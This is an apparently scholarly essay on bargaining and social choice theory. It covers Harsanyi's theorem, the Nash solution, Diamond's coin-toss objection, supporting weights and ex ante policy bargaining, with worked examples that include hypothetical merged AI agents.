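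Such a group may also choose an option when every member prefers another. Suppose the trustee values an outcome at u₁ + u₂ minus half the gap between the two utilities. The outcome has a value of 0.5 whether Ana or Ben gets the painting, so the coin toss also has a value of 0.5. Suppose the trustee could instead give the painting to the museum and give Ana and Ben a print each, with a utility of 0.3 for each of them. The prints have a value of 0.6, so the trustee chooses them, although Ana and Ben both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

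Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz, Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who apply the Pareto principle to outcomes that are certain but not to lotteries. One reason for this restriction is that Ana and Ben both want the toss only because neither knows who will lose it, and whoever loses would have been better off with a print. This may be a good reason for a public authority to override them both, but it is a poor reason for a bargain to do so, since Ana and Ben have to decide whether to sign before they know how the coin lands. At that point both would gain by replacing the trustee with one who tosses the coin.

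In 2013, Alex Mennen used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI acting for all people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. He argued that any other expected-utility maximizer can make a choice that is worse for everyone. His premises are that each person and the AI satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that for at least one pair of options, everyone prefers the same one.

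These premises are only about strict preferences, but Mennen derives Pareto indifference from them. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between A and B. Since everyone prefers C to D, everyone also prefers A mixed with a small chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D. The AI must share this preference however small the chance is, so by continuity it cannot strictly prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that it cannot strictly prefer A to B either. The AI is therefore indifferent between them, and Harsanyi's theorem applies.

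Mennen directs the argument at people who would add a term for equality to the AI's utility function. He accepts that equality matters, but thinks people's own aversion to risk already accounts for its value. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two options, but the extra term makes the AI prefer one of them. If the other option is then made slightly better for everyone, the AI will still prefer the first, against everyone's wishes. The trustee who buys the prints is an example.

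The argument compares expected-utility maximizers only with one another. It gives Ana and Ben no reason to reject a merged agent that ranks lotteries by the Nash product. That agent never prefers an option that is worse for both of them, because if both expected gains are higher, so is their product. Using Mennen's conclusion against the Nash product requires a separate reason why the merged agent must maximize expected utility. Mennen's reason is that people widely regard the axioms as necessary for any rational agent.

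The theorem guarantees that some pair of lotteries exists on which a different maximizer goes against everyone, but not that the AI will ever face that pair. Mennen also assumes that the population and its preferences are fixed, and that everyone assigns the same probability to each outcome.

Harsanyi's premises also don't require the AI to leave each person at least as well off as they would be without it. Suppose that without the AI, Ana and Ben would go to court over the painting. Each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning it, and there would be a 40 per cent chance that it went to the museum to pay the lawyers. A fair coin would raise both their chances to 50 per cent. An AI that gives their utilities unequal weights would give the painting to one of them, and the other, left with nothing, would rather go to court. With equal weights, the tie-break could lead to the same result.

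Whether this counts against the weighted sum depends on the merged agent's purpose. No moral theory should require a kidnapper's consent before the police free the victim, even though the kidnapper would be worse off. But bargainers who are free to walk away have no reason to sign an agreement that leaves them worse off than no agreement would.

### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967) directly attacked the premise about the group. In Epstein and Segal's version of Diamond's example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin for it. As with the painting, the independence axiom requires a government that gives both citizens equal weight to be indifferent between these policies. Yet many people would strictly prefer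 the coin, because it gives B a fair chance. Sen made the same complaint in 1970, objecting that if only final states matter to a group, the way it chooses between them cannot matter.

The argument against Diamond needs little formalism. Under the sure-thing principle, if one option is at least as good as another however the uncertainty turns out, it is at least as good overall. The possibilities in the painting example are as follows.

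| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ana has the painting | Ben has the painting |
| Give it to Ana | Ana has the painting | Ana has the painting |

Giving the painting to Ana and tossing a coin for it have the same result if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the results differ, but the group considers them equally good. Either way, giving Ana the painting turns out no worse than tossing the coin, so anyone who still prefers the toss has to explain what is better about it.

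Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* that the sure-thing principle applies to social decisions too. He answered no to the question in the paper's subtitle, whether welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality. He also argued, in a point that Epstein and Segal discuss at length, that even if random chances had moral value, a government would not need to create any, because accidents of birth and personal history already distribute advantages at random. He saw no reason why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". One of his examples is a policy of using genetic engineering to reassign people's genes at random, which hardly anyone would think morally better than accepting the genes that nature has assigned.

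Epstein and Segal agree about the genes, but deny that the example counts against Diamond. Under their condition, the group should toss a coin only if it is indifferent between the two results. Before anyone is born, the group may be indifferent about who gets which genes, and the natural lottery then provides the fair chance. After that, another lottery may add nothing and can even make things worse. They give the same reply to the objection that someone who values tosses would have to toss the coin again as soon as it landed. If Ana has won a fair toss, she and Ben no longer have equal claims, so there is no reason to toss again.

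On this reply, the value of a toss depends on which past events the group counts as chances its members have already had. Epstein and Segal leave open when the history begins and what weights apply at the start, so a government cannot use their theory to determine whether nature has already tossed the coin for the two citizens. Ana and Ben can avoid some of this difficulty because they have an agreed starting point, the situation in which they begin to bargain.

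Sen also objected that utilitarianism considers only the total of people's utilities and ignores how unequal they are. This objection differs from Diamond's, and the two can conflict. A group that cares about inequality in final outcomes can still maximize expected utility, but it must then give up the Pareto conditions for lotteries, as in the case of the prints. Diamond's concern about unequal chances is compatible with the Pareto conditions but not with the independence axiom. A supporter of the Nash product can therefore appeal to Diamond, but gets little help from a concern for final equality.

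### Putting fairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome offers a way to keep both the coin toss and the independence axiom. On his account of fairness, as Sharadin, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, explains it, people's claims to a good should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. An indivisible good makes this impossible, so a lottery serves as a surrogate, with each person's chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. If Ana's claim to the painting were twice as strong as Ben's, she should get a two-thirds chance. (The Nash solution would still give her one half, since it takes no account of claims beyond the disagreement point and the available options.)

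If Ben gets no chance, his claim counts for nothing, which is unfair to him. Broome holds that a full description of the outcome should include this unfairness. "Ana has the painting after a fair toss" and "Ana has the painting because the trustee gave it to her" are then different outcomes, and the group can prefer the first. The sure-thing argument no longer works, because the two entries under heads in the table are not the same outcome.

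Suppose losing a fair toss has a utility of 0.2 for Ana or Ben, because it is better than being passed over, and winning still has a utility of 1. Each then has an expected utility of 0.6 from the toss. The unweighted sum of their expected utilities is 1.2 for the toss and 1 for an outright gift, so a trustee who maximizes the sum will strictly prefer the toss. The trustee can do so without violating any axiom, because the toss is now worth more to Ana and Ben themselves.

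This solution works only if fairness affects Ana's and Ben's own utilities. Suppose instead that the trustee cares how the decision is made, but Ana and Ben don't. Suppose also that the trustee could replace the toss with a rule that gives Ana the painting if the trustee wakes up in a good mood, which has a probability of one half. Ana and Ben would be indifferent between the two arrangements, but the trustee would prefer the toss. Under Broome's description, the trustee's preferences would satisfy the independence axiom but violate Pareto indifference, Harsanyi's other premise.

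A more general worry is that redescribing outcomes can make any ranking of lotteries fit the expected utility formula, as long as numbers can represent the ranking. We can name the lottery in the description of each outcome, as in "Ana has the painting, as a result of lottery L", and give every outcome of L the number that the ranking assigns to L. The expected utility of L is then that same number. If every such description is legitimate, the independence axiom excludes none of these rankings, and requiring a group to obey it adds no constraint.

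Broome answers by limiting how outcomes may be described. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfair treatment seems to pass this test, but the mere name of a lottery does not. The test keeps the axiom from being empty, but what the axiom rules out then depends on a prior judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Two people can both accept the axiom and still disagree about the coin, because one thinks Ana and Ben may reasonably care about their chances and the other thinks they may not.

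The new outcomes also cause a problem for Harsanyi's theorem. Its proof uses lotteries that mix outcomes in any proportion, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. But it is hard to see how Ana could be certain of getting the painting by winning a fair toss, since a toss she is certain to win is not fair. Someone who adopts Broome's descriptions must either allow preferences over lotteries that could never take place or find a proof that doesn't need them.

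Even if we accept the descriptions, they don't justify the full ranking that the Nash product gives. For the painting, the product ranks a 60-40 toss above a 70-30 toss, and that above an 80-20 toss. Expected utility could match this ranking only if the description of each outcome included the exact odds, which nearly specifies the lottery itself, and if the utilities followed the product formula. Broome's idea can explain why a group might strictly prefer a fair coin to an outright gift, but it does not turn the Nash product into an expected utility in any informative way.

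### Other reasons to toss a coin

Peitler thinks the coin's appeal comes at least partly from considerations unrelated to how a group should rank lotteries. People may care about the procedure itself. Ben may mind losing a public toss less than seeing the trustee hand the painting to Ana, and Ana may enjoy the painting more if she knows that Ben had a chance. The public toss is then better for both of them than the same toss in secret, so a trustee who maximizes expected utility can strictly prefer it. Peitler therefore suggests imagining that the trustee tosses the coin in secret, and asking whether the toss still seems better than both of its results.

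A coin toss is also the obvious way to break a tie, but a trustee can use one as a tie-breaker without thinking it better than either result.

Finally, a coin prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring one side. Epstein and Segal mention the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped to force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, which he thought was the fairest method and the only way to guard against "partiality and oppression". Peitler accepts that such a safeguard can be valuable, but sets it aside because a theory of how bargains ought to turn out can assume an unbiased arbitrator. Ana and Ben may not be able to assume that a trustee they have yet to appoint will be unbiased.

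Peitler prefers to understand fairness as equal consideration, which need not lead to equal results or equal chances. As evidence that arbitrators share this view, he cites the American Arbitration Association, which promises fair resolutions and also reports that its arbitrators clearly favour one party in more than 94.5 per cent of cases. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because arbitrators usually have to decide who is in the right, and one party often has the better case, whereas Ana and Ben have equal claims.

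The secret coin is a good test for an impartial arbitrator. Many people will prefer the toss less strongly when nobody can see it, and they have little reason to give up the independence axiom for the group. But Ben still has his own reason to want the toss. A secret coin gives him the same half chance of the painting as a public one, and he can refuse any agreement that gives him no chance. He does not have to believe that the toss is fairer, or better from an impartial point of view, than giving the painting to Ana. They can agree on a coin toss because neither will accept less, without having a group preference for the axioms to constrain.

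## How a single bargain fixes the weights of a sum

The Nash product and the weighted sum rank lotteries differently, but within one convex problem they can have the same best point. If Ana and Ben reach an efficient agreement, we can almost always find weights for which that agreement also maximizes the weighted sum. For the Nash solution, a short formula gives the weights.

### Supporting weights

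Suppose Ana and Ben also have to divide a field. Ben's utility equals his share. Ana's is the square root of hers, so the first few square metres matter most to her. If Ana gets a share x, then u₁ = √x and u₂ = 1 − x, and the Pareto frontier is the curve

u₂ = 1 − u₁².

The curve bulges away from the origin, so for any lottery between two different divisions, some definite division is better for both agents.

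On a graph of the two agents' utilities, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and higher sums correspond to lines further out. With two agents, a hyperplane is a line, so by the supporting-hyperplane theorem, every point on the edge of a convex set has a line through it with the whole set on one side. At a point on the Pareto frontier, we can choose this line so that neither agent's weight is negative. No feasible point then has a higher sum under the line's weights, which are called the point's supporting weights. Their ratio is the rate at which the line trades one agent's utility for the other's. If Ben loses 2 whenever Ana gains 1 along the line, her weight is twice his.

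One of the weights may have to be zero. If Ben gets the whole field, the utilities are (0, 1), which is efficient because Ana can gain only if Ben loses. But the first sliver of land adds so much to Ana's utility that any positive weight on it moves the maximum to a point where she has some land. A weighted sum therefore selects (0, 1) only if Ana's weight is zero. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, give an exact condition that covers such cases. A point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it can be selected by maximizing a finite series of weighted sums, each over the points that tied for best in the one before. The earlier sums may include zero weights, but the weights in the last must all be positive. For (0, 1), it is enough to maximize Ben's utility first and then any sum with positive weights. The second step would matter if several outcomes gave Ben the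 whole field and some were worse for Ana than others.

### The weights at the Nash solution

The Nash solution does not need zero weights. If both agents can gain from an agreement, both do gain at the solution, since otherwise the product would be zero. Let g₁ = u₁ − d₁ and g₂ = u₂ − d₂ be their gains there, and take any other feasible point, which gives Ana a more and Ben b more than the solution does (either number may be negative). Because the feasible set is convex, we can move a fraction t of the way towards that point. The product of the gains is then

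(g₁ + ta)(g₂ + tb) = g₁g₂ + t(g₂a + g₁b) + t²ab.

When t is small, the last term is negligible next to the middle one. If g₂a + g₁b were positive, a small step would therefore increase the product, which is impossible because the product is already at its maximum. So g₂a + g₁b is at most zero, and dividing by g₁g₂ gives

a/g₁ + b/g₂ ≤ 0.

No feasible point therefore beats the Nash solution on the weighted sum with the weights

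w₁ = 1/(u₁ − d₁) and w₂ = 1/(u₂ − d₂).

Nash uses these weights in his proof, without naming them, when he chooses units that put the solution at (1, 1). For two people dividing a good, Rachmilevitch writes the first-order condition in terms of marginal utility, which is what a little more of the good would add to an agent's utility. Each agent's marginal utility divided by that agent's gain must be the same for both.

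Multiplying each agent's gain by their weight gives 1 for Ana and 1 for Ben. So under a single choice of weights, the Nash solution both maximizes the weighted sum and makes the weighted gains equal. Shapley (1967) required this combination in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, where an outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining*, traces such weights to Harsanyi's work of 1963 and to Shapley, who thought of them as rates of exchange between the agents' utilities. According to Matveenko, Yaari (1981) described Shapley's two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*.

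The converse also holds, and Matveenko proves the two statements equivalent for smooth, strictly curved frontiers. A short argument covers any convex problem. Suppose that, under some positive weights, a point maximizes the sum and gives each agent the same weighted gain, c. At any other feasible point that leaves neither agent below the disagreement point, the weighted gains add up to at most 2c, so their product is at most c². The first point therefore has the largest product and is the Nash solution.

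The equality of the weighted gains is weak support for calling the bargain fair, because the weights are whatever makes the gains equal. If an agreement gave Ana little, her weight would be large for that very reason. It does tell us something about where the solution lies. As Rachmilevitch notes, with two agents the Nash solution is always between the point with the highest unweighted sum and the point with equal gains. When neither Ana nor Ben gets anything without an agreement, the highest sum would give her a quarter of the field and equal utilities would give her about 38 per cent. The Nash solution gives her a third. (With three or more agents, someone's utility can fall outside the corresponding range.)

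### What happens when the disagreement point moves

Substituting the frontier into the product gives the third. With disagreement at (0, 0), Ana and Ben maximize u₁(1 − u₁²). The derivative, 1 − 3u₁², is zero when u₁ = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and Ben's utility is then about 0.67. The weights are 1/0.58 and 1/0.67, so w₁/w₂ is about 1.15. The slope of the frontier confirms this ratio, since at the solution Ben loses 2u₁, or about 1.15, for each unit Ana gains.

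Now suppose Ben would keep a third of the field if they failed to agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 1/3). The product becomes u₁(2/3 − u₁²), which is largest when u₁² = 2/9, so Ana's share falls from a third to two ninths.

| Disagreement point | Agreed utilities | Gains | Weights | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.58, 0.67) | 0.58 and 0.67 | 1.73 and 1.50 | 1.15 |
| (0, 1/3) | (0.47, 0.78) | 0.47 and 0.44 | 2.12 and 2.25 | 0.94 |

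Ana's preferences, Ben's preferences and the possible divisions are the same in both rows. Only the consequences of failing to agree have changed, and the larger weight has moved from Ana to Ben. The weights therefore result from the bargain. A trustee told to maximize 1.15u₁ + u₂ will give Ana a third of the field, but Ana and Ben can write that instruction only after working out that she should get a third, or something equivalent.

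Matveenko asks whether a society could instead arrive at the weights by trial and error. In one such procedure, an arbitrator starts with some weights, finds the point on the frontier where the weighted gains are equal, takes new weights from the slope there, and repeats. For the field with disagreement at (0, 0), equal weights lead to the point where both utilities are about 0.62. The slope there gives a ratio of 1.24, and the next rounds give 1.12, 1.17 and 1.14, approaching 1.15. But whether the ratios converge depends on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier is a quarter circle, u₁² + u₂² = 1, a ratio that starts at 2 alternates between 2 and 1/2 forever. Matveenko's stability condition also fails for more sharply bent curves such as u₁³ + u₂³ = 1. Even when the procedure works, every step uses the frontier and the disagreement point, so it is only a way to compute the bargain.

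For the field, the answer in the single-point sense is yes, but this is a modest result. Every efficient agreement has supporting weights, even a very lopsided one, so their existence shows little more than that Ana and Ben's agreement is efficient. It also doesn't settle the question in the ranking sense. The trustee who maximizes 1.15u₁ + u₂ prefers the utilities (0.9, 0.19) to (0.5, 0.6), because the sums are about 1.23 and 1.18. The Nash product ranks them the other way, at 0.17 against 0.30. The weighted sum and the Nash product are highest at the same feasible point, but they rank some other points differently.

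### Corners and flat stretches

On a smoothly curved frontier like the field's, each pair of positive weights selects exactly one point. Other frontiers have corners and flat stretches. If there are only a few outcomes and the agents can draw lots between them, the frontier consists entirely of straight edges that meet at corners.

A corner has a range of supporting weights. In the house example, the Nash solution was to rent the house out, with utilities of 16 for Ana and 12 for Ben. The formula gives weights of 1/16 and 1/12, a ratio of 0.75, which is at the end of the range. Under these weights, turning the house into Ana's studio, with utilities of 20 and 9, has the same sum as renting, 2. Any ratio strictly between 0.5 and 0.75 makes renting the only best plan, so if Ana and Ben want a trustee who will reliably rent the house out, they should use a ratio such as 0.6.

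The problem is harder to avoid on a flat stretch, where all the points share the same supporting weights. The product of gains still selects one of them, because it has a unique maximum whenever both agents can gain (Narahari 2012, *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*). But a merged agent that has only the weights is indifferent between all the points on the stretch, and if its creators change the weights even slightly, it moves to one end of the stretch or beyond.

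Dai's example with opposed goals has a frontier like this. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and the other wants staples. Each assigns a utility of 1 to any outcome in which at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 to everything else. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance if they fight a destructive war or take half the universe each. If they build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If the chances are known in advance, the AI with the less likely goal will refuse to merge. Dai thinks it should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 per cent chance of success.

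Suppose the successor could achieve the paperclip goal with a probability of 0.95 and the staple goal with a probability of 0.94, and that both AIs would get nothing without a merger. The Nash solution is a fair coin toss between the two projects, which gives the AIs expected utilities of 0.475 and 0.47. The supporting weights are 1/0.475 and 1/0.47. With these weights, either project pursued without a coin toss has a weighted sum of 2, and so does the coin toss. The successor is therefore indifferent between all three. If it then finds a way to raise the chance of success with staples to 0.941, it will choose staples without tossing the coin.

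In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point using the example of dividing a cake. Alice and Bob each have a utility proportional to the amount of cake they get, and they want to merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo finds the result unsatisfactory for any choice of weights. If one of them has the larger weight, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

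Unlike the painting, a cake can be cut in half, so Alice and Bob can have equal amounts without a lottery. But each of them is indifferent between half the cake for certain and a half chance of the whole cake, so a merged agent that respects Pareto indifference must be indifferent between splitting the cake and tossing a coin for it. Cutting the cake therefore does not remove the difficulty, which comes from the shape of their utilities.

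One reply to Ngo is that agents who really value cake in proportion to its amount should welcome a merged agent with equal weights, because it will give the cake to whichever of them it can bake more for. Suppose the merged agent can bake 11 cakes for one of them or 10 for the other, and before they merge, each is equally likely to be the one who could get 11. If the merged agent always bakes only for that one, each expects 5.5 cakes. If it always divides its baking capacity equally, each expects only 5.25. This difference in how many cakes it can bake for each also removes the tie, because (5.5, 5.5) is now a corner on the frontier of expected utilities, and any ratio of weights between about 0.91 and 1.1 selects it.

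This answer works well if Alice and Bob bargain before chance decides which of them takes fewer resources to supply. If they already know, equal weights give one of them nothing, as in Dai's example, and whoever would get nothing won't agree. Ngo accepted the point about expected amounts, but replied that the approach quickly fails once the bargaining is less idealized, for example because the two cannot fully trust each other.

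### Tossing the coin before merging

Another reply is to accept that no weights will select the middle of a flat stretch, and to toss a coin before any weights apply. Let C be the point the agents have agreed on, between the ends A and B of the stretch. They build an AI that first tosses a coin weighted to match the position of C. Depending on the result, it then permanently becomes a maximizer that aims at A or one that aims at B. Before the toss, both agents have the same expected utilities as at C, so they have no reason to prefer any other way of reaching it. In effect, the bargain sets a probability distribution from which the merged agent draws its weights. If C is a corner or a point on a curve, no toss is needed.

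For the painting, the two possible maximizers are easy to build. One gives more weight to Ana's utility and the other to Ben's, and each has a unique best outcome. Dai's two AIs could likewise use a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer.

If the flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve at each end, no weighted sum has either endpoint as its only best point. Suppose the stretch goes from A = (2, 1) to B = (1, 2), with a circular arc joined to each end without a corner. The stretch and the arc have the same slope at A, so A maximizes a weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then it ties with B and every point between them. If Ana's weight is even slightly larger than Ben's, the maximizer moves past A onto the arc.

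In practice, the agents lose very little. Let the arc beyond A be part of a circle centred on (1, 0), and the arc beyond B part of one centred on (0, 1). With disagreement at (0, 0), the Nash solution is (1.5, 1.5), halfway along the stretch. If the coin decides which agent's weight is 10 per cent larger than the other's, the maximizer will choose about (2.046, 0.951) or its mirror image, and each agent's expected utility is about 1.499. With a difference of 1 per cent, the shortfall from 1.5 is about 0.00001. By making the difference smaller, the agents can get as close to C as they like, but they never reach it.

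They can reach it exactly with a series of maximizations like the one Che and colleagues use. If the merged agent first maximizes u₁ + u₂ and then breaks ties in favour of Ana's utility, it selects only A. Its ranking of lotteries satisfies the independence axiom but violates continuity, because no gain in Ana's utility can make up for even the slightest loss in the sum. It is therefore not strictly an expected-utility maximizer, though Ana and Ben seem to have no reason to object to that.

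Ngo replies that Harsanyi's theorem gives a group one weighted sum, not a probability distribution over several. An arrangement that requires its weights to be drawn at random therefore does not fit Harsanyi's form, even if every agent the draw could produce does.

The two sides address different senses of the question. The coin-toss merger succeeds in the single-point sense, because the toss reaches C or comes arbitrarily close to it, and C maximizes the sum under its supporting weights. The agent left in charge after the toss can also be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Ngo's rejoinder concerns the ranking sense, and he is right that no weighted sum gives a reason to insist on the toss.

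This matters for how the agents build their successor. If they hand everything to a maximizer with the supporting weights and leave the toss to its discretion, it may skip the toss, and it certainly will if tossing costs anything. The toss therefore has to be part of the agreement, either as something Ana and Ben do before they appoint a trustee or as a fixed first step that the trustee cannot reconsider. (Whoever loses may still want to back out, and the winner's weights will then govern every later decision as well.)

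The coin-toss merger also weakens Dai's conclusion about voluntary mergers, because the paperclip and staple AIs can agree to become one of two rational agents, chosen at random. The conclusion holds only if we treat the pair, before the coin lands, as a single agent that ranks the toss strictly above every other option. The AIs can agree to the toss without such a ranking, just as Ana and Ben could.

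## Bargaining over one decision at a time or over a whole policy

A single bargain sets one pair of weights on the agents' utilities. Agents who settle each problem as it comes up usually end up with different weights for different problems, which can leave them all worse off than they would be under a single agreement made in advance.

Suppose Ana and Ben also share a van, and both want it next Saturday. The town will give one of them a stall at the fair, and each has an equal chance of getting it. The van is worth 10 to whoever has the stall and 2 to the other, who only has errands to run. If they can't agree, the van stays in the garage and the utilities are (0, 0). They will therefore face one of two games:

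- game 1, in which Ana has the stall and the options are (10, 0) and (0, 2);
- game 2, in which Ben has the stall and the options are (2, 0) and (0, 10).

If they wait for the town's decision and then apply the Nash solution, they toss a coin in either game. In game 1, if Ana gets the van with probability p, the product of their expected utilities is 10p × 2(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Their expected utilities are then (5, 1). In game 2, the coin toss gives them (1, 5). Ex ante, before the town decides, each has an expected utility of 3.

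They could instead bargain now over policies, which specify what to do in both games. If Ana always gets the van, the ex ante utilities are (6, 0), and if Ben always gets it, they are (0, 6). If it goes to whoever has the stall, they are (5, 5). Lotteries between policies give the rest of the feasible set, whose Pareto frontier runs from (6, 0) through (5, 5) to (0, 6). The largest product of utilities is 25, at (5, 5), so the Nash solution gives the van to whoever has the stall, without a coin toss.

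| When they apply the Nash solution | Game 1 | Game 2 | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the game | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Before, to policies | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |

Compared with tossing coins, each agent gives up a 50% chance of the van when it is worth 2 to them and gains a 50% chance of it when it is worth 10. Each coin toss is efficient within its own game, so nobody looking at one game alone would notice the loss.

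Bargaining over each game separately went wrong because the two compromises weight Ana's and Ben's utilities differently. By the formula for supporting weights, the coin toss in game 1 has weights of 1/5 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so w₁/w₂ is 0.2. In game 2, the ratio is 5. The policy that reaches (5, 5) maximizes the sum of their utilities with equal weights in both games.

The policy depends only on the fact that Ana and Ben each have five times as much at stake in one game as in the other. It does not depend on comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's, because the choice of units does not affect the Nash solution.

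### One ratio for every game

In 2010, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that this holds in general. In his example, two players can either divide a few euros or give one particular player an aircraft carrier and the other nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the player with the carrier option about an even chance of getting it. If neither player knows in advance who will have that option, each expects a quarter of a carrier. Always giving the carrier to the player with the option would double that.

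Armstrong's result is that a policy is Pareto-optimal ex ante exactly when a single ratio of weights is maximized in every game, with some rule for ties. For the proof, let game j occur with probability pⱼ, and let the policy choose the point (aⱼ, bⱼ) in it. Both agents accept these probabilities, and they can draw lots within each game. Ana's ex ante utility is p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ, and Ben's is p₁b₁ + … + pₙbₙ. If Ana's weight is w₁ and Ben's is w₂, the weighted sum of their ex ante utilities is

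p₁(w₁a₁ + w₂b₁) + … + pₙ(w₁aₙ + w₂bₙ).

Suppose first that both weights are positive and that the policy maximizes the weighted sum in every game. Each bracket is then as large as it can be, so no other policy has a higher total. A policy that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher total, so no such policy exists and the original is Pareto-optimal.

For the converse, suppose that a policy is Pareto-optimal ex ante. The set of ex ante utilities is convex, because we can mix two policies by mixing what they do in each game. So there are weights under which the policy maximizes the weighted sum of ex ante utilities. If the policy did not maximize the sum under these weights in some game with positive probability, we could change its choice in that game alone. This would raise one bracket and leave the others unchanged, so the total would rise, which contradicts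 the fact that the policy already maximizes it. The policy must therefore maximize the sum under the same weights in every game with positive probability.

The two halves of the proof are exact converses if each game has finitely many options and lotteries between them, because every efficient policy then has positive supporting weights. If a frontier is curved, an extreme policy may require a weight of zero for one agent, as when Ben gets the whole field. Ties must then be broken in favor of the agent with zero weight, or the policy may waste something that agent wants. With positive weights, every way of breaking ties is efficient, and the choice affects only how much each agent gets.

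Ties also determine when a policy needs a coin toss. With two agents, a tie occurs only in a game whose frontier has a straight stretch with a slope that matches the weights. If no two games have straight stretches with the same slope, an efficient policy tosses a coin in at most one of them. The coin toss for the painting was unavoidable because the painting was the only thing to bargain over. Agents who face many different decisions can balance most of their claims by giving way to each other in different games.

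The result also covers games that Ana and Ben will play one after another, since we can add up their utilities from all the games instead of averaging them. Armstrong notes that the games must then be independent. If the first game is over a left shoe and the second over a right shoe, whoever wins the left shoe will value the right one more. Ana and Ben would have to treat the two games as one, with every division of the shoes as an option. This problem does not arise if only one of the games will take place, because expected utility is always a sum over mutually exclusive events.

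Armstrong concedes that his theorem does not determine the ratio. In the van example this hardly matters, because any ratio strictly between 1/5 and 5 leads to the same policy. But if the frontiers are curved, almost any change in the ratio helps one agent and harms the other, so the agents must bargain over it. Since they do this only once, Armstrong's objection to bargaining game by game does not apply. He suggests using the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, or setting the ratio by a currency that both agents value, such as dollars. Agents can therefore accept the theorem and still use the Nash solution to choose between policies.

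One objection is that the theorem reveals no fault in the Nash solution, because which bargains are efficient depends on what the bargainers know. If Ana and Ben first meet after the town has given Ana the stall, (5, 1) is an efficient agreement, and no policy could make both of them better off from there. This is correct, and it limits the theorem to agents who can reach an agreement before they know which game they will play. People who design a merged agent are in that position, since most of its decisions lie in the future. (Whether Ben would still accept the policy once he knows that Ana has the stall is a separate problem.)

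### When timing makes no difference

Economists had studied the timing of such choices before Armstrong. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considered rules that select a point from every feasible set that is convex and comprehensive. A set is comprehensive if, whenever a pair of utilities is feasible, so is any pair that gives neither agent more.

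Suppose that Ana and Ben will face problem S with probability p and problem T otherwise. Their expected problem, pS + (1 − p)T, contains every pair of ex ante utilities that some policy can reach. A rule F is linear if the solution to the expected problem is always the expected solution:

F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T).

Under a linear rule, it makes no difference whether the agents apply it before or after they learn which problem they face. The Nash solution is not linear, since in the van example the left side is (5, 5) and the right side is (3, 3). By Myerson's first theorem, a rule that is both linear and Pareto-optimal must be utilitarian, meaning it maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities with the same weights in every problem.

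The second half of Armstrong's proof shows why. Let C be a problem whose frontier is a quarter circle, so that each point on the frontier has only one ratio of supporting weights. Let T be any other problem, and suppose C and T are equally likely. By linearity, the average of F(C) and F(T) is the solution to the expected problem, so it is efficient there. Some ratio must therefore support both F(C) and F(T). Only one ratio supports F(C), so F(T) maximizes the weighted sum with that ratio. Since T could be any problem, the same weights apply to every problem.

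Myerson's conclusion is stronger than Armstrong's because it rests on a stronger premise. Armstrong considers a single list of games with fixed probabilities, and a different list can have a different ratio. If Ana and Ben apply the Nash solution to policies, they use one ratio for all the games on their list. This satisfies Armstrong's condition but not Myerson's, which would require the same ratio for every list they could have faced.

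The second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, which requires each agent to do at least as well when the agents settle early as when they wait. Myerson shows that any rule satisfying concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives the agents equal gains, measured on some fixed scale. In the van example, equal gains would give Ana and Ben about 1.67 each if they wait and 5 each if they settle early. An egalitarian rule can therefore be very wasteful when agents apply it game by game, but it never gives them a reason to delay.

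With the Nash solution, one of them may have such a reason. Suppose Saturday is equally likely to bring a prize that only one of them can have, worth 10 to either, or a joint job worth 6 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If they wait until Saturday to bargain, they will toss a coin for the prize or take the job, so their expected utilities are 5.5 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben. If they instead apply the Nash solution to the whole policy beforehand, Ben gets a 70 per cent chance of the prize to make up for the job, and each has an expected utility of 4.5, so Ana would rather wait.

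The second calculation assumes that they get nothing on Saturday if they don't agree on a policy, which seems wrong if they can still bargain on the day. The disagreement point for the early bargain should then be (5.5, 3.5), and since no policy improves on that for both of them, early bargaining changes nothing. In the van example, the corresponding disagreement point is (3, 3), and the Nash solution is still (5, 5). Agents who can always fall back on later bargains can expect to do at least as well by bargaining early, but what they would get from the later bargains affects how they share the gains.

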